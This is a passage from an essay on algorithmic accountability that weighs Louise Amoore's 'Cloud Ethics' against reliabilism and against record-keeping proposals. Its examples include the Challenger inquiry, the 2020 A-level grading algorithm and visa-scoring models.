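Suppose, though, that researchers could do this for a border model, and found a neuron that responds to late bookings and raises the score. They still couldn't learn from the weights who labelled the training records, why the border force chose its target, or who set the threshold. This supports Amoore's view that an algorithm extends well beyond its code. But these facts are in contracts, emails and people's memories, and the border force could write most of them down in a few pages. Those pages would be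 useful even though people would misremember some of their reasons, as Butler would expect.

### Trust without transparency

Durán proposes a way to decide whether to trust a model without examining its internal workings. According to his "computational reliabilism", a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true outputs. Durán looks for signs of reliability in technical performance, in the expert knowledge and established science behind the design, and in testing and debate by other people.

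Durán's main example of failure is a classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, and the model scored 0.954 on AUC, a standard measure. This means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Durán still considers the model unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and because the designers ignored what other researchers know about crime. He adds that showing which facial traits produced the model's outputs could not justify believing them.

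This understates the value of transparency, which can also give people reasons to disbelieve an output. If an explanation had pointed to the curve of the mouth, someone might have asked whether the non-criminals were smiling. Another of Durán's cases is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. Rich Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that researchers noticed the problem because the pattern appeared as a readable rule in a simpler model trained on the same data.

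Reliabilism does have the advantage of not requiring a complete account. It suits drug research. For example, an AI system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team behind the proposal accepted limits on when to rely on the system. Further laboratory tests then supported the team's belief in the drug.

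A border force has much less evidence to go on because, like the lender, it seldom learns whether its refusals were right. Reliability can also vary from place to place. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the outputs from IBM's Watson for Oncology matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán also admits that he hasn't settled how to weigh conflicting signs of reliability. Even perfect reliability wouldn't help the student whom GOV-1 rejects, because she would have every reason to believe its verdict but still wouldn't know what to do about it.

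## What Amoore proposes instead: restoring doubt and defending the unattributable

Amoore's fullest example of restoring doubt comes from the Challenger disaster. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan set up the Rogers Commission to find the cause. Its members included the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb as a graduate student.

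### The Challenger inquiry

Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past them and eroded the rubber. In Amoore's account, the temperature at launch was 28°F (−2°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the seals, warned NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA's managers answered that the evidence was incomplete, because leaks had happened on warmer days too, and they left temperature out of the decision. They could also point to 24 earlier missions, none of which had been lost.

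NASA told the commission that the chance of a failed mission was 1 in 100,000. Feynman said that at this rate NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years between accidents. By Amoore's account, he then asked the people who had worked on each component to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The seal engineers wrote 1 in 25, the figure for the engines was 1 in 200, and none of the estimates was close to NASA's.

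At a public meeting he clamped a piece of O-ring and cooled it in iced water. Amoore writes that the rubber broke apart, but she quotes him as saying that it had "no resilience" at 32°F, meaning that it didn't spring back. A ring that stays squashed leaves a gap for gas. She adds that he refused to sign the commission's report when he discovered that it had gained a tenth recommendation praising NASA. His own findings appeared in a separate appendix.

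In that appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman gives a different origin for some of these numbers. The 1 in 25 came from a safety officer, Louis Ullian, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He doesn't mention 1 in 200. For the main engines, he reports estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer. Amoore relies mainly on Feynman's later memoir, which may explain the differences. Feynman also leaves the cold out of the appendix, where he bases his case about the seals on erosion.

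The corrected figures complicate the story that managers suppressed a doubt shared by the people closest to the hardware, because Rocketdyne's engineers were 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's. Anyone who collects estimates this way still has to decide which to believe.

### Was Feynman correcting an estimate?

Amoore says that Feynman wanted to dramatise how incalculable the risk was, not to correct NASA's figure. The appendix is strong evidence against this. Feynman noted that the main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, that gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He put the chance of failure for the shuttle as a whole at around one per cent, and said it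 was difficult to be more accurate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

Her account of how the doubts disappeared is better supported. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it still stands. Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as the fitted curve. Feynman saw little wrong with the formula except "believing the answer".

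So he recovered the doubts in each component to produce a better estimate. This makes the method more useful than Amoore's version of it, because an agency can act on a one per cent risk, but it's hard to know what to do about an incalculable one.

Amoore's own account also poses a problem for a politics of doubt, because NASA's managers used doubt to justify the launch. They correctly called the engineers' evidence incomplete, but they made the engineers prove the launch dangerous when they should have had to prove it safe themselves. Whether doubt favours caution depends on who has the burden of proof. In the 2021 forum of reviews to which Amoore replied, Nathaniel O'Grady raises a related worry with the example of a nun in John Shanley's play *Doubt*, whose doubts about her own vocation turn into suspicion of other people. Border officers, too, usually stop travellers because they doubt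 them.

### Devices that "speak" and people who take risks

Amoore also wants researchers to let devices "speak" of their limits, as she thinks the O-ring did in the glass of water. That is, people should find out where a device fails and show the result in public. Feynman had to set up the test that exposed the O-ring's failure, buying the clamp and choosing the temperature. Testing facial recognition in bad light is the same kind of work.

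Amoore wonders whether anyone could now ask software designers to write down the probability that their part of a model will fail, given that designers reuse the model's errors. A simpler obstacle is that designers, officers and applicants may not agree on what counts as a failed visa decision, whereas everyone can see whether a shuttle has come back.

The third part of her method is what Michel Foucault called parrhesia, or risky speech. The speaker commits herself to the truth of a claim, goes against prevailing opinion, and puts herself at risk. Foucault contrasted this with performative speech, whose effect is known beforehand, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. Amoore values parrhesia because nobody knows what will follow from it, whereas the consequences of a model's output are already arranged.

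Amoore counts Feynman's appendix as parrhesia, or truth-telling at personal risk. But he was a Nobel laureate whose iced-water test was reported in the New York Times. The Thiokol engineers probably risked more when they contradicted their customer, NASA, on the eve of the launch, but failed to stop it.

As a member of a presidential commission, Feynman had access that most critics lack and that a refused visa applicant could not get. He lists his sources in the appendix: the records of the review before each flight, Ullian's testimony and reports, interviews with managers and engineers at Marshall, informal talks at Rocketdyne, and a visit to NASA's Johnson centre. His success therefore depended on a good deal of the "qualified" transparency that Pasquale favours. Amoore's method can't replace disclosure, because critics need access to find the doubts they want to restore.

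### Attributes and the unattributable

In the summer of 2020 the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so an algorithm determined their grades. Amoore explained to Fleur Johns that students could receive only grades within the range their school had achieved before. A student at a school where nobody had ever got the top grade in physics could not get it either, however well she knew the subject.

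That ceiling is an attribute in Amoore's sense, a feature that a model assigns to a person from patterns in other people's data. The answers the student would have written in the exam are unattributable, because nobody could assign them to her in advance.

Amoore extends the idea to politics, where people sometimes demand things that nobody has yet recognised as a possible demand. If a company trained a hiring model on its records from 1950, nothing in them would represent the claim that women should have the same jobs as men. In the introduction to *Cloud Ethics*, she describes software that monitored the 2015 protests in Baltimore over Freddie Gray's death. It extracted the words on placards, such as "police terror", from photographs on Instagram and used them as features. If police break up gatherings that such a system flags, people may never get to state their demand. She calls this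 a double foreclosure because the model reduces many possible futures to one output, and the institution then acts on it in a way that rules out the other futures.

Her fear is most convincing where prediction leads to prevention, as it could at a protest. It is weaker elsewhere, because people can object to a prediction once they hear about it, as the A-level students did when they marched with placards reading "Fuck the Algorithm". Meadway (2020) reports in *‘Fuck the Algorithm’* that Scotland dropped the moderated grades in favour of teachers' assessments, and Wales, England and Northern Ireland quickly followed.

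Amoore told Johns that this was a turning point because the students rejected the idea that anyone could calculate their potential, rather than asking for a fairer algorithm. The slogan fits that reading, but it also fits a simpler complaint about unfairness. An opinion piece in Dazed noted that the system had lowered 40 per cent of grades, with disadvantaged state school students hit hardest, while private schools saw the largest rise in top grades. Amoore said this was partly because very small classes, which are common in fee-paying schools, kept their teachers' grades. A better algorithm could have reduced that unfairness, and some of the marchers might have been satisfied with one.

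Two other details count against treating the protests as a victory for the unattributable. First, transparency helped the protesters. The algorithm used fixed rules and no machine learning, so teachers and computer scientists could partly work out how it discriminated, as Amoore acknowledges. Second, a teacher's assessment is also a guess about an exam the student never sat, so only a later exam would have left the result open. The writer in Dazed adds that teachers consistently under-predict the grades of Black and working-class students.

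### Project Maven

Amoore is less impressed by the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, in which the company supplied image recognition to the American military. She calls their protest necessary but far from sufficient, because it separated war from commerce and did not challenge the underlying science. Her example is the Dexterity Network, a project funded by Google and the US Department of Defense that helps robots recognise and grasp three-dimensional objects. A company can leave a military contract and keep developing recognition techniques that armies will later use.

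This is true, but unlike most protesters, the employees had a specific contract that specific people could refuse. Amoore reaches much the same verdict on the public AI registers and on the legal challenge to the Home Office's visa algorithm. She finds many responses insufficient but does not say what would be enough, and she told Johns that she did not set out a political project in the book.

### Gilbert, Thornton and Amoore's reply

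Emily Gilbert, another reviewer in the forum, asks whether a focus on opacity "seems to shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms". Gilbert is unsure how Amoore would deal with racial bias, and points out that armies invest in AI partly because it can do more than its designers planned. Telling a general that his targeting system is partial and complex won't persuade him to give it up. Pip Thornton, who wants critics to focus on the big technology companies, doubts that people can resist attribution while whole industries profit from it.

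Amoore replies that asking for partial accounts gives people more places to look for responsibility. If critics of police facial recognition blame only Amazon, they may overlook the police force that bought the system and the officials who chose its threshold. This reply answers Thornton fairly well, since those places can include the companies.

It works less well against Gilbert, because having more places to ask questions doesn't oblige anyone to answer them, and each contributor can blame the others. On race, Amoore writes that technology should have to "carry the weight of its weightings", and admits that she has only begun to work out how.

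Amoore has a case against quick fixes. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, recalls that Google altered its results after the scholar Safiya Noble criticised what a search for "black girls" returned, yet searches for Asian girls or Latinas still brought up sexually explicit material. But people discovered that the fix was incomplete by running the searches and comparing the results, which is the usual way to find discrimination.

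Amazon's experimental hiring tool raises the same difficulty. It learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked applicants down for attending a women's college. *For cloud ethics*, an essay that applies Amoore's ideas to the case, argues that the tool only matched patterns, without assessing any woman's competence. That would still be true if Amazon had balanced the data. But a rejected woman's more immediate complaint is that the tool might have rated a man with the same record higher, and Amoore's reply gives her no way to pursue it.

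### Who must answer, and with what records

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) offers most of what the reply lacks. It treats accountability as a social practice in which a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a group of citizens, demands an explanation from an actor, judges it, and can impose consequences. It depends on shared norms about when someone owes an explanation and what counts as a good one. The actors are a system's designers and users, since an algorithm can't answer for itself or face a penalty.

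Johnson's comparison with a collapsed bridge shows how many parties can share responsibility without it disappearing. If a beam fails, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly, or somebody let too much traffic across. Each question involves a standard that someone should have met. Algorithms mostly lack such standards, for instance on how to select data or when to call a model accurate. Johnson thinks public demands for an explanation can help create the duty to give one, which is a good description of what the A-level students did. Johnson leaves open what the sanctions should be.

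Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, concentrate on the evidence a forum would need. They borrow from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records that allow the same kind of review, from the commissioning of a system to any later investigation. For a visa model, these might cover why the ministry wanted it, where the data came from, how it performed in tests, what the officer saw on screen, and what happened to the applicant afterwards. A judge could review most of these records without understanding the model's weights.

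They also suggest recording the options that designers dismissed, which is very close to what Amoore wants to recover. She borrows the novelist John Fowles's idea of the "trace of the rejected alternative", the other way a story could have gone. In a ministry's files, that trace could be a memo explaining why officials chose a threshold of 0.6 over 0.7.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation that records everything will overwhelm its reviewers and endanger people's privacy. They accept that even good records may reveal little about business models or power, and achieve little unless someone can act on them. Johnson's forum can't judge much without such records, which in turn do little good without a forum. Neither proposal settles when an institution should refrain from predicting at all, which is what matters most to Amoore. But Johnson points out that if the public banned algorithms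 from some kinds of decision, the ban would itself be a norm that forums could hold people to. Such a ban may be the most practical way to protect the unattributable.

### An illustration: a border agency

Amoore gives no procedure, so this is only an illustration of how a border agency might apply her view. Before introducing a visa model, the agency could ask the labellers, designers and officers separately how often they expect their own part to mislead, and publish the full range of answers. It could also record which targets and thresholds it rejected, and why.

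A separate team could then try to make the system fail. The shuttle programme had such a team for its flight software, and Feynman considered its work to be of the highest quality. The team tested each release as a suspicious customer would and took any error very seriously. Feynman also reported that managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money.

Once the model was in use, the agency would need a rule about who benefits from doubt. If several versions of the model disagreed about an applicant, for example, officers could not use the score to refuse her. She could add facts missing from the records, such as a relative's illness that explains her odd route. The agency could decide never to score people on their attendance at protests, and an outside body could have the power to suspend the model.

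All this would take time, and the agency would sometimes admit a person it would otherwise have rightly refused. Amoore might also object that the agency had turned doubt into one more form to fill in. NASA's reviewers wrote down their arguments for accepting the risks before each shuttle flight, and NASA still launched Challenger.
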